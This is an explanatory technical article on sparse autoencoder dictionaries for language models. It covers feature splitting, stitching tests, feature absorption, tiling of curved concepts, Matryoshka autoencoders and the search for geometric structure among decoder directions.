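Leask and colleagues devised a test for whether a feature in a larger dictionary adds information that a smaller one lacks. They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary each time from 768 to 98,304 features and keeping the same sparsity penalty. As the dictionary grew, the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, and the average number of active features per token rose from 35 to 44. They also used two dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

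An autoencoder's reconstruction is a plain sum, so one can add a feature from another dictionary simply by adding its term:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢwᵢ + Σ gⱼvⱼ

The first sum runs over the small dictionary's features and the second over the features from the larger one, with strengths gⱼ and decoder directions vⱼ. The offset b is a weighted average of the two autoencoders' offsets, which are almost identical. The directions need no adjustment because both autoencoders rebuild the same activations.

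Adding a feature to the small dictionary should lower the error if the feature carries information the dictionary lacks, and raise it if the dictionary already represents that information, because the sum then counts it twice. Leask and colleagues added the features of a 1,536-feature dictionary to a 768-feature one, one at a time. The error tended to fall when the feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the small dictionary was below about 0.7, and to rise when it was above. They call features below this threshold novel features and those above it reconstruction features. A reconstruction feature may be a near copy of a feature in the small dictionary or a finer version of one.

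The counts for this pair appear in an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*:

| Kind of feature | Error fell | Error rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

About 43% of the larger dictionary is therefore novel, although the post's summary gives about 35%. The threshold works well for novel features, 96% of which reduced the error, but it is less reliable for reconstruction features, because almost a third of them also reduced it.

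One of the novel features in the larger dictionary fires on "make sure". The closest feature in the small dictionary fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the novel feature is only 0.35. On text that activates the novel feature, reconstruction error rises by 0.59 in the small autoencoder and 0.29 in the larger one. By contrast, both dictionaries have a feature for "with", and the cosine similarity between these two features is 0.99.

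Novel features could also be a side effect of training the two autoencoders separately. To check this, Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size and found that 94% of features had a match above 0.7. Differences between training runs would therefore account for only about 6% of features, far less than 43%.

### Why a threshold of 0.7?

Bussmann and Leask call the cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case shows why adding a feature might stop helping near that value. Suppose an activation is exactly c times the new feature's direction v, and the small dictionary's nearest direction w has a cosine similarity of ρ with v. The small dictionary's best reconstruction using w alone is cρw, which leaves a squared error of c²(1 − ρ²). Adding the new feature at strength c reconstructs the whole activation, so the existing cρw becomes the error, and its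 square is c²ρ². The addition helps if ρ² is less than 1 − ρ², so ρ must be below about 0.71.

In Gemma the threshold was only 0.4, possibly because several features of the small dictionary combine to reconstruct v. For example, three perpendicular directions that each have a cosine similarity of 0.41 with v can together reconstruct half of its squared length, which is the break-even point in the simple case.

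"Novel" is therefore a matter of degree. With a similarity of 0.6, a feature counts as novel even though the small dictionary can already rebuild 36% of its squared length. This makes it hard to draw a clean line between new coverage and splitting, particularly when a broad feature splits many ways. In the discussion of the post, its authors reported that a weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary corresponds to features for individual days in the 49,152-feature one, and that its direction is close to their average. If a parent is the average of m children whose directions all have a cosine similarity of s with one another, its similarity with each child is

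√((1 + (m − 1)s)/m)

For seven children with s = 0.5, this is 0.76, so all seven would count as reconstruction features. With s = 0.3 it is 0.63, and all seven would count as novel features. Some of the 657 novel features could therefore be pieces of broader features, although the method still correctly identifies features whose information the small dictionary mostly lacks.

The formula also shows why a broad feature tends to sit among the features it splits into on a map that combines several dictionaries. In the first case, the parent is more similar to each child (0.76) than the children are to one another (0.5).

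### Swapping features

Reconstruction features can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. They linked every pair of features from the two dictionaries whose cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the small dictionary's features in each connected group with the larger dictionary's. In some groups, one feature from the small dictionary was linked to two from the larger one, as in ordinary splitting, while in others several features from the small dictionary were linked to one from the larger. Bricken and colleagues' graph also shows merging, although the two studies linked features differently. Leask and colleagues suspect that a merged feature in the larger dictionary combines the features it replaces, and tested this by training further autoencoders on the decoder directions.

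Adding all 657 novel features to the 768-feature dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-feature dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller dictionary's, so novel features account for only about half of the improvement. Most individual swaps increased the error, but they nearly always reduced the number of active features per token. Since the larger dictionary has a lower error, the swaps must reduce the error when enough of them are made together.

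Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting the novel features from each size in turn and retraining the decoder. A combined dictionary of 40,214 features had a lower error than the original one with 98,304. This suggests that many features in the largest dictionary make the description sparser rather than add information. But the combined dictionaries used far more features per token. One with 10,485 features used about 110 per token, compared with 44 in a standard dictionary of 12,288. This makes a fair comparison difficult, because an ordinary autoencoder would also have a lower error if it could use that many.

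### Do most features split?

Stitching measures how much of a larger dictionary is new, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured how much of a smaller dictionary reappears in larger ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and a Llama model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They matched decoder directions one to one between dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. When they matched features by activation instead, the figure was 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the Llama model.

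Features that fired more often were more likely to persist. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. So splitting is common but doesn't happen to every feature. By contrast, in k-means, a method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters, all the clusters shrank as their number grew. The main uncertainty is whether these results hold for language models' activations, since an embedding model represents a whole text at once.

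Peng and colleagues also followed a feature for the prefix "a" as the dictionary grew. In the 512-feature dictionary, it fired on 96% of examples with the prefix "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the "a" feature fired on only 24%, 34% and 39% of them. Separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of these examples instead, a case of feature absorption. In much larger dictionaries, a feature for "a" as a whole reappeared.

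The dip disappeared when the small dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest ones, which suggests that the sparsity setting caused it. However, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies. Feature counts therefore don't show whether the pieces are concepts the model itself uses.

Features in larger dictionaries also seem to miss more of the text they should respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested 2,500 features from each of 29 Gemma Scope autoencoders for sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires on text that should activate it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of about 1 million. At a given size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token. Absorption would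 cause such a decline, but these averages don't establish that it was the cause.

### Does the number of features level off?

A larger dictionary might keep finding finer features indefinitely, much as a shorter ruler gives a longer measurement of a coastline. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) makes this comparison and tests the idea on small networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks solved three four-bit parity tasks (deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even), so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer.

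With a sparsity coefficient of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept rising at every size tested, and with a coefficient of 10 the autoencoder suppressed the features entirely. A plateau is therefore good evidence about a network only if the sparsity penalty is in a suitable range, which the researchers could recognise because they had designed the tasks. Nobody has found such a plateau for Claude 3 Sonnet, where coverage of concepts was still increasing at 34 million features.

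## Does splitting reveal finer concepts or follow from the training objective?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which a large enough dictionary would recover. A small dictionary has too few features to represent each true feature separately, so it has broader features that each combine several. On this view, the single base64 feature in their smallest dictionary stands for several true features that the model already had.

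The conjecture fits their idea of a feature. They supposed that a model has a "basic set" of meaningful directions, which combine to form more complex ones, but left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Their stitching experiments showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. The fine features of large dictionaries could still be atomic, but they could also result from the training objective. The objective rewards an autoencoder for using few features per token, so it may favour specific features whether or not the model uses them as units.

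### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested features on identifying the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction of the activation. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. Then they looked for the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe.

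One or two features usually stood out for each letter, so the autoencoders had learned something like "starts with S", but none of these features matched the probes. In autoencoders with few active features per token, the letter features were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words, while those in autoencoders with many active features caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

One autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 3, has a clear "starts with S" feature with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A feature for variants of "short" fires instead. That feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about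 as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the main feature normally would.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relies on that contribution. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" feature had an effect of more than 6, while no other feature reached 0.5. When they first subtracted the probe direction from the "short" feature, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over the general one's role on that word.

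Splitting does not always leave such gaps. In a layer 0 dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l. A classifier that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one that used a single feature, and adding more features barely improved the score further. These two features are easy to recognise and together cover the letter. By contrast, the label "starts with S" gives a reader no reason to expect that the feature does not activate on "short".

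To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main letter features. They counted a case only if one other feature was at least slightly similar to the probe and clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token.

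The true rate is probably higher, because this count leaves out cases where several features share the absorption or where the letter feature fires weakly. The test also covers only layers 0 to 17, because after layer 17 the model has already moved the letter information to a later token, so changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

Absorption may also explain why letter features are unreliable for controlling the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model give a different letter by turning off the feature for the correct letter and turning on the feature for another. This often worked in layers 7 to 9, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. It also worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 features than with dictionaries of 65,000.

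### How the penalty can make a cluster

A small example shows why training favours absorption and how absorption affects a feature map. It has a parent concept p, such as "starts with S", and two children, k₁ for "short" and k₂ for "snake". Each concept has its own direction of length 1, all three directions are at right angles, and each concept has strength 1 when present. The parent is present whenever a child is, so the activation for "short" is p + k₁.

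A dictionary with one feature per concept needs two features of strength 1 to rebuild this activation, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. Alternatively, the dictionary could have a merged feature with the direction

m₁ = (p + k₁)/√2

This feature reconstructs the activation by itself with a strength of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. The merged feature lowers the penalty by 0.59λ every time "short" appears, as long as the parent feature stays inactive. The dictionary doesn't need any extra features, because it still has one for the parent and one for each child.

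The merged feature has a cosine similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with its parent. The merged features for "short" and "snake" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the parent component. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, that is 24 standard deviations above the average for two random directions. The penalty would therefore make a map show "short" and "snake" in a tight cluster around "starts with S", even though the three concepts were all at right angles to each other.

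Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern with artificial data. They trained an autoencoder with four features on four concepts, each represented by a direction perpendicular to the others in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept (the child) could appear only together with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing when the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's feature became a blend of the two concepts' directions. The features for the other two concepts were unaffected.

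They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let δ be the fraction of the parent's direction that the child feature has absorbed, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average L1 penalty for the pair is λ times

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that parent and child occur together and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone. The cost falls steadily as δ rises, so training pushes towards full absorption. (In this proof the merged direction can be longer than 1, so the cost of a joint occurrence drops from 2 to 1 instead of 1.41.) Switching to a TopK-style autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, doesn't remove the incentive. A merged feature takes one of the limited active places instead of two, which leaves a place free to rebuild something else, and the researchers found the same pattern there.

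Real concepts vary in strength and do not always occur together, and both facts weaken the effect. When the parent's strength varied, the child feature typically fired at 1.27 and the parent feature at 0.22, which implies a cosine similarity of about 0.61 between their directions. When the child also occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the strengths were 1.05 and 0.67, which implies a similarity of about 0.31. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

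If two children each have a cosine similarity of c with their parent and share nothing else, their similarity with each other is c². The 0.5 in the worked example becomes 0.38 in the first of these cases and 0.10 in the second. Two features like "short", which has a similarity of 0.12 with the letter direction, would have a similarity of only 0.014 with each other. That is less than the typical chance similarity in Gemma's residual stream, so absorbing a first letter would barely move these features on a map.

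The worked example, with a parent as strong as its children, is therefore close to an extreme case. The absorbing features that Chanin and colleagues found usually had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, presumably because a word's first letter is a small part of what the model represents about it. A parent such as "San Francisco" might make up much more of its children's activations, and a feature might absorb several parents at once. Chanin and colleagues tested only first letters, so their results don't show how much absorption contributes to clusters based on meaning.

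### Taking features apart

Sparsity can also merge independent concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. This would reduce the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41, as in the absorption example. The features for blue square and blue circle would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and those for blue square and red circle a similarity of 0.

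Unlike absorption, this requires more features, so it becomes possible only as the dictionary grows. "Blue" would then appear to split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", even though the larger dictionary has learned nothing new about colours or shapes.

If features form this way, the decoder directions of a large dictionary should be combinations of fewer shared directions. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-autoencoder, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first. Their meta-autoencoder for a GPT-2 small dictionary with 49,152 directions had 2,304 meta-features, about four of which were active for each direction.

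For a feature that fires on Albert Einstein, the active meta-features stood for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby broke down into sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption would produce letter components like these, since "rugby" always starts with R. Other components look more like associations than parts of the concept. The feature for the Android operating system, for example, included Californian cities along with mobile phones and operating systems.

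The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a substantial part of the typical feature is not a combination of these shared directions and may be specific to that feature. Leask and colleagues also tested the meta-feature labels by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asking which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so the test was much easier than telling a feature for Einstein from one for Isaac Newton or Niels Bohr.

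The meta-features also resembled the ordinary features of a dictionary of similar size. Replacing each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The broad features of the small dictionary look more like parts that make up the fine ones than summaries of them, which reverses the 2023 view.

However, the decomposition doesn't show whether the model treats Einstein as a unit. A model could store him as a combination of "scientist", "German" and "famous", and later layers could still respond to the combination in ways they don't respond to any single part. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose, so researchers should choose the size that suits the task. They note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

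In a 2026 follow-up, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained the two autoencoders together so that the main one would avoid directions that are easy to break down. If w is a feature's decoder direction and ŵ is the meta-autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the penalty for that feature is proportional to

exp(−‖w − ŵ‖²/σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the penalty fades as the reconstruction gets worse. It is at its largest when the reconstruction is perfect and close to zero when the direction has little in common with the others.

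Levinson compared a jointly trained autoencoder of 20,480 features with an ordinary one for GPT-2 large. Joint training lowered the average absolute correlation between the firing of two features by 7.5%, but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. In a test where a language model used a feature's description to tell real examples from altered ones, it raised the average score from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

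These gains are small. Only 51.6% of the features scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder in the main comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four others averaged 0.00215. If the measurements are comparable, joint training lowered the correlation by only about 2% relative to those four. The results for Gemma 2 9B pointed the same way, but Levinson describes them as only directional because training had not finished.

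The ordinary autoencoder had one feature for the word "too", while the jointly trained one had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". The ordinary autoencoder also had one feature for "let", which the jointly trained one split into three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. These are real differences in meaning that the ordinary autoencoder had combined. But splitting did not clearly improve the description scores. The single "too" feature scored 0.727, and its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

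Levinson's strongest penalty made the features overlap more, not less, and greatly increased the reconstruction error. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their closeness reflected real structure in the data. If so, some features would stay close together even in an autoencoder whose objective discouraged it.

### Tiling a curve

Absorption and composition distort concepts that the model represents. An autoencoder may also divide one continuous concept into pieces that have no counterpart in the model. Engels and colleagues expected this for concepts that lie on a circle.

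Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a single circle, which varied only in their position around it. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features tiled the circle, with each feature covering its own arc. If the features are equally spaced, neighbours are 45 degrees apart with 8 features (cosine similarity 0.71) and 15 degrees apart with 24 (cosine similarity 0.97).

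If the circle has a radius of 1 and the autoencoder rebuilds every point exactly from the two nearest features, the strengths of those two features add up to an average of 1.27 with 4 features around the circle, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Tiling the circle with more features therefore keeps lowering the penalty, but each additional feature lowers it by less.

These small reductions in loss could still matter in a large dictionary. A concept that is either present or absent needs just one feature, and more bring no benefit. A common curved concept could keep gaining features, because slightly lowering the loss on a frequent concept can reduce the total loss more than adding a feature for a rare one. The dictionary would then grow without finding many new concepts.

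Michaud and colleagues worked out when this happens. They assumed that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n features is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that rare concepts are very rare, and a small β means that tiling keeps paying off slowly for a long time. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found by a dictionary of N features grows only as

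N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so the share of features that find a new concept shrinks towards zero. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts grows in proportion to N. In one simulation of the bad case, just one concept was curved. A dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because the rest of its features tiled the curve.

Michaud and colleagues do not know which case applies to real models. On artificial hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough for runaway tiling under several of their estimates of α. But those estimates are speculative. One comes from how quickly firing rates fall across the features of Gemma Scope dictionaries, with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. They interpret these slopes as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula gives the slope as −(1 + α), so α would be negative and tiling would not run away.

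They consider another result the best argument against runaway tiling. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features stopped helping the autoencoders after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Distance from the centre corresponds to the strength of a concept, which probably varies in real models, and this distance did vary in the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 small.

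Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B also show little sign of very dense tiling. If 24 features were evenly spaced on a circle, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its nearest neighbours, and few features in these dictionaries have a neighbour that close. Some dictionaries have between 10 and 100 such features, but in the one the researchers examined, all of those neighbours were dead. Looser tiling remains possible, because eight features evenly spaced on a circle would have nearest-neighbour similarities of only 0.71.

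Looser tiling seems to occur in real models. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts such as years, temperatures and colours, they counted how many features an autoencoder needed to reconstruct the activations. Reconstruction kept improving as the number of features rose well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so the autoencoders were spreading the concept over more features than necessary. When the concept was years, most autoencoders had some features that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade.

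Each feature is fairly easy to label on its own, but the label describes one section of a curve. A map with separate dots for the 1980s and 1990s might therefore suggest a boundary that the model doesn't have, though the seven days of the week do seem to be separate.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

If the objective causes absorption, changing the objective should reduce it. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka autoencoder, after the nested Russian dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It has a single dictionary whose first features also form a smaller dictionary, whose first features form a smaller one still, and so on. Each of these nested dictionaries has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it. Leaving out a small term that revives dead features, the loss is

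L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum runs over the chosen dictionary sizes.

The "starts with S" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent feature is in a small inner dictionary and the child features are in the outer one. The activation for "short" is p + k₁, which has a squared length of 2. If the parent feature fires, the inner dictionary rebuilds p and leaves a squared error of 1. If it does not fire because a merged feature has replaced it, the inner dictionary leaves an error of 2. The full dictionary rebuilds the activation in both cases. With an L1 penalty, absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. A penalty that strong would shrink a feature of strength 1 almost to zero anyway.

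The protection works only if a cut separates the parent from the child. If both are in the outer part of the dictionary, with no cut between them, nothing in the loss stops the child from absorbing the parent. Bussmann and colleagues tried fixed cuts and random cuts that change during training. With random cuts, any two features are sometimes on different sides.

The first comparison of ordinary and Matryoshka autoencoders used artificial concepts arranged in a tree, where a child could occur only with its parent. The ordinary autoencoder's parent features stopped firing when a child was present, and parents and children had similar decoder directions. The Matryoshka autoencoder's parent features kept firing, and its decoder directions matched the true ones and overlapped little with one another.

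They also found absorption in a small model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A reader of that dictionary might conclude that the model did not treat Lily as a female name.

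On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka autoencoder had much less absorption than ordinary autoencoders that also averaged 40 active features per token, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. It was also better at tasks such as detecting or removing a chosen concept. As the dictionary grew, its results often improved or held steady, while other designs' results tended to get worse.

*SAEBench*, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, broadly supports these findings. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka autoencoders had substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs in those tests. The paper also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features at different sparsity levels, and that it increases the compute needed for training.

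Nesting does not solve the problem of curved concepts either. The Matryoshka autoencoder, one of five types that Bhalla and colleagues tested, also spread concepts such as years over partly redundant features. The nested loss encourages general features to stay general, but each feature still has a single direction, so representing a curve takes several features.

The decoder directions of Matryoshka features were also less similar to their nearest neighbours than those of ordinary features. This is the most direct evidence that the objective affects feature maps, because the language model was the same and only the autoencoder's training changed. Part of the closeness between features on a map of an ordinary dictionary must therefore come from the autoencoder's training. A map of a Matryoshka dictionary would probably have looser clusters, but its arrangement from general to specific features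 would be weak evidence about the language model, since the loss imposes it.

OrtSAE, a 2025 method that Levinson compares with joint training, acts on closeness even more directly by penalising pairs of decoder directions with high cosine similarity. This may help separate concepts, but it makes OrtSAE a poor basis for a feature map, because the training objective suppresses the similarity that the map is supposed to show.

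### Weighing the two explanations

The best evidence that splitting tracks real distinctions comes from the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder trains only on activations, so a feature's effect on the output provides an independent check. The base64 features for letters and digits pass this check because their effects on the next token differ in the way the tokeniser requires. If the autoencoder were only dividing one concept to reduce the sparsity penalty, there would be no particular reason for the division to fall where the right prediction changes.

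Stitching also showed that many features in larger dictionaries carry information that smaller dictionaries lack. In Levinson's examples, the features for "too" and "let" split into meanings that any English dictionary would separate. Even absorption involves real distinctions, because a feature for "short" can absorb "starts with S" only if the model represents "short".

However, features that tile a continuous curve would also pass the check on predictions, because a feature for the 1980s and one for the 1990s would make different words more likely. Different effects on predictions show that the activations differ, but not that there is a boundary between them.

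The case that splitting follows from the training objective rests on experiments where researchers knew the true structure of the data. Autoencoders trained on concepts at right angles learned blended directions, and autoencoders trained on a single circle learned 24 features. In both cases, the objective alone was enough to produce these results. Splitting also depends on settings unrelated to the language model. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, the letter features split more when fewer features were active per token. Sparsity also seems to have caused the absorption of Peng and colleagues' "a" feature. If splitting reflected only the model's own concepts, these settings would not matter so much.

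Experiments on artificial data show that the training objective can produce such features, but not how many features in a real dictionary result from that objective. The first-letter experiments are the best evidence from a real model, and in them the shared component was too small to create a visible cluster.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The finer features often respond to real differences in the text and in the activations, but their number depends heavily on dictionary size and sparsity, so the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet are poor evidence that the model has eleven San Francisco concepts. Features that have absorbed the same parent do have something in common, but the cosine similarity between them measures how much of the parent each has absorbed, not how close the underlying concepts are.

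The experiment on "short" suggests a way to tell the explanations apart in a particular cluster. Chanin and colleagues removed the shared direction from a specific feature and checked whether the feature still affected the model. Researchers could do the same for the San Francisco features by estimating their shared direction, subtracting it from each, and testing what remains. If each remainder has its own effect on the model's predictions, and the effect changes sharply from one feature to the next, the features probably represent separate concepts. A gradual change would suggest tiling, and no remaining effect would suggest that the split added nothing.

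## Is there structure larger than a cluster?

Most of the clusters described so far contain a handful of features. Li and colleagues (posted October 2024, published in *Entropy* in March 2025) looked for structure across whole dictionaries from Gemma Scope, most of which had 16,384 features. At the "atom" scale, the smallest, they searched for a geometric pattern that repeats throughout the dictionary. At the "brain" scale they looked for a few very large regions that each respond to one kind of text, and at the "galaxy" scale, the largest, for the overall shape of the cloud of decoder directions.

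### Parallelograms

The small-scale pattern comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as one vector. In some of them, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". If a, b, c and d are the vectors for the four words in that order, then

b − a ≈ d − c

and the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Its other two sides run from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen". A trapezoid has only one pair of parallel sides. An example is Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, where the two steps from country to capital point the same way but differ in length.

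*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) traces the pattern to how often words occur together in text. In its theoretical model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes that determine which words it tends to appear with. The model reproduces the parallelograms and explains an earlier finding that an analogy still holds even after researchers remove every word pair that illustrates it from the training text.

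It is less clear that decoder directions should form parallelograms than that activations should. If an autoencoder has one feature for "royal" and another for "female", it can rebuild "queen" without a separate feature, so the parallelogram would exist among the activations but not in the dictionary. It would also appear in the dictionary if the features were merged, with each one representing a combination of concepts. Leask and colleagues describe an imaginary dictionary with one feature for each combination of colour and shape. Its directions for blue square, blue circle, red square and red circle form an exact parallelogram, because the step from square to circle is the same in both colours. Many parallelograms among decoder directions would therefore suggest that the dictionary contains merged features.

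Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms and trapezoids formed by decoder directions, but found mostly noise. They computed the differences between pairs of directions, about 134 million pairs for a dictionary of 16,384 features, and grouped the differences with k-means. Any two differences in the same group should form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if all the differences are first scaled to the same length.

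One possible reason is that every decoder direction has length 1. Suppose "man" is m, "woman" is m + f, "king" is m + r and "queen" is m + f + r, where m, f and r are equally long and at right angles. Once all four vectors are scaled to length 1, the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are about 16 degrees apart. This would distort the pattern but not make it random.

Li and colleagues suspected something else and went back to the activations of Gemma-2-2b's early layers, where many features correspond to a single token. Using word pairs from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), they found that most sets of four words were far from forming a parallelogram in these activations too. Word embeddings have the same problem. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) reports that the vector differences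 between word pairs with the same relation have an average cosine similarity comparable to that of randomly chosen words. Embeddings can still pass some standard analogy tests because the right answer is often the word closest to the third word in the question.

The researchers blamed "distractors", directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to meaning. In layer 0, the direction in which the word pairs varied most mainly reflected word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the trapezoid. Other distractors had no clear interpretation.

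The paper used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to remove them. LDA finds the projection that makes the differences between groups as large as possible relative to the spread within each group. Here each group consisted of the steps for one relation, such as country to capital. After the projection, these steps formed tight groups, and the sets of four words came much closer to forming parallelograms and trapezoids.

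LDA would probably produce neat shapes in any case, because the researchers tell it which relation each word pair belongs to. With fewer word pairs than dimensions, there is almost always a linear projection that sends all the steps in a group to the same point, even if the groups are random. Li and colleagues don't report how many pairs they used, a test on pairs left out of the fit, or a run with shuffled relations. But they found that LDA separated the relations more easily in layer 12 than in early layers. Overfitting alone wouldn't explain that, because it should be equally easy in every layer.

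In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raised a similar objection to the related claim that language models represent categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides and corners) and place hierarchically related concepts at right angles. They found these patterns "practically everywhere", including where they shouldn't be, and got similar results from random material.

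A projection is more convincing if it predicts something outside the data used to fit it. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) describes one such test on GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. The researchers used 123,454 analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to d" to learn a single transformation of all the word vectors that brought b − a + c closer to d. The transformed vectors were better than the originals at predicting how people and language models complete analogies. This gives some reason to think that a suitable projection can expose real structure, at least in word embeddings.

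However, not every relation can be a fixed step. If adding a vector v to "hot" gives its antonym "cold", then adding v to "cold" should give "hot". Both can be true only if v is zero. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* uses this argument to show that a model's internal representation of a task can't always be a difference between word vectors.

The evidence for parallelograms in Gemma comes from activations, after applying a projection fitted to the relations. Li and colleagues do not show any parallelograms among the decoder directions, although they write in their abstract that the small-scale structure of features "contains" them.

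### From co-occurrence to lobes

In an animal's brain, neurons with similar functions often sit close together, as in the auditory cortex. In their middle-scale analysis, Li and colleagues looked for the equivalent in a dictionary, a large group of features that fire in the same documents and have similar decoder directions. They call such a group a lobe, and their analysis starts from which features fire together.

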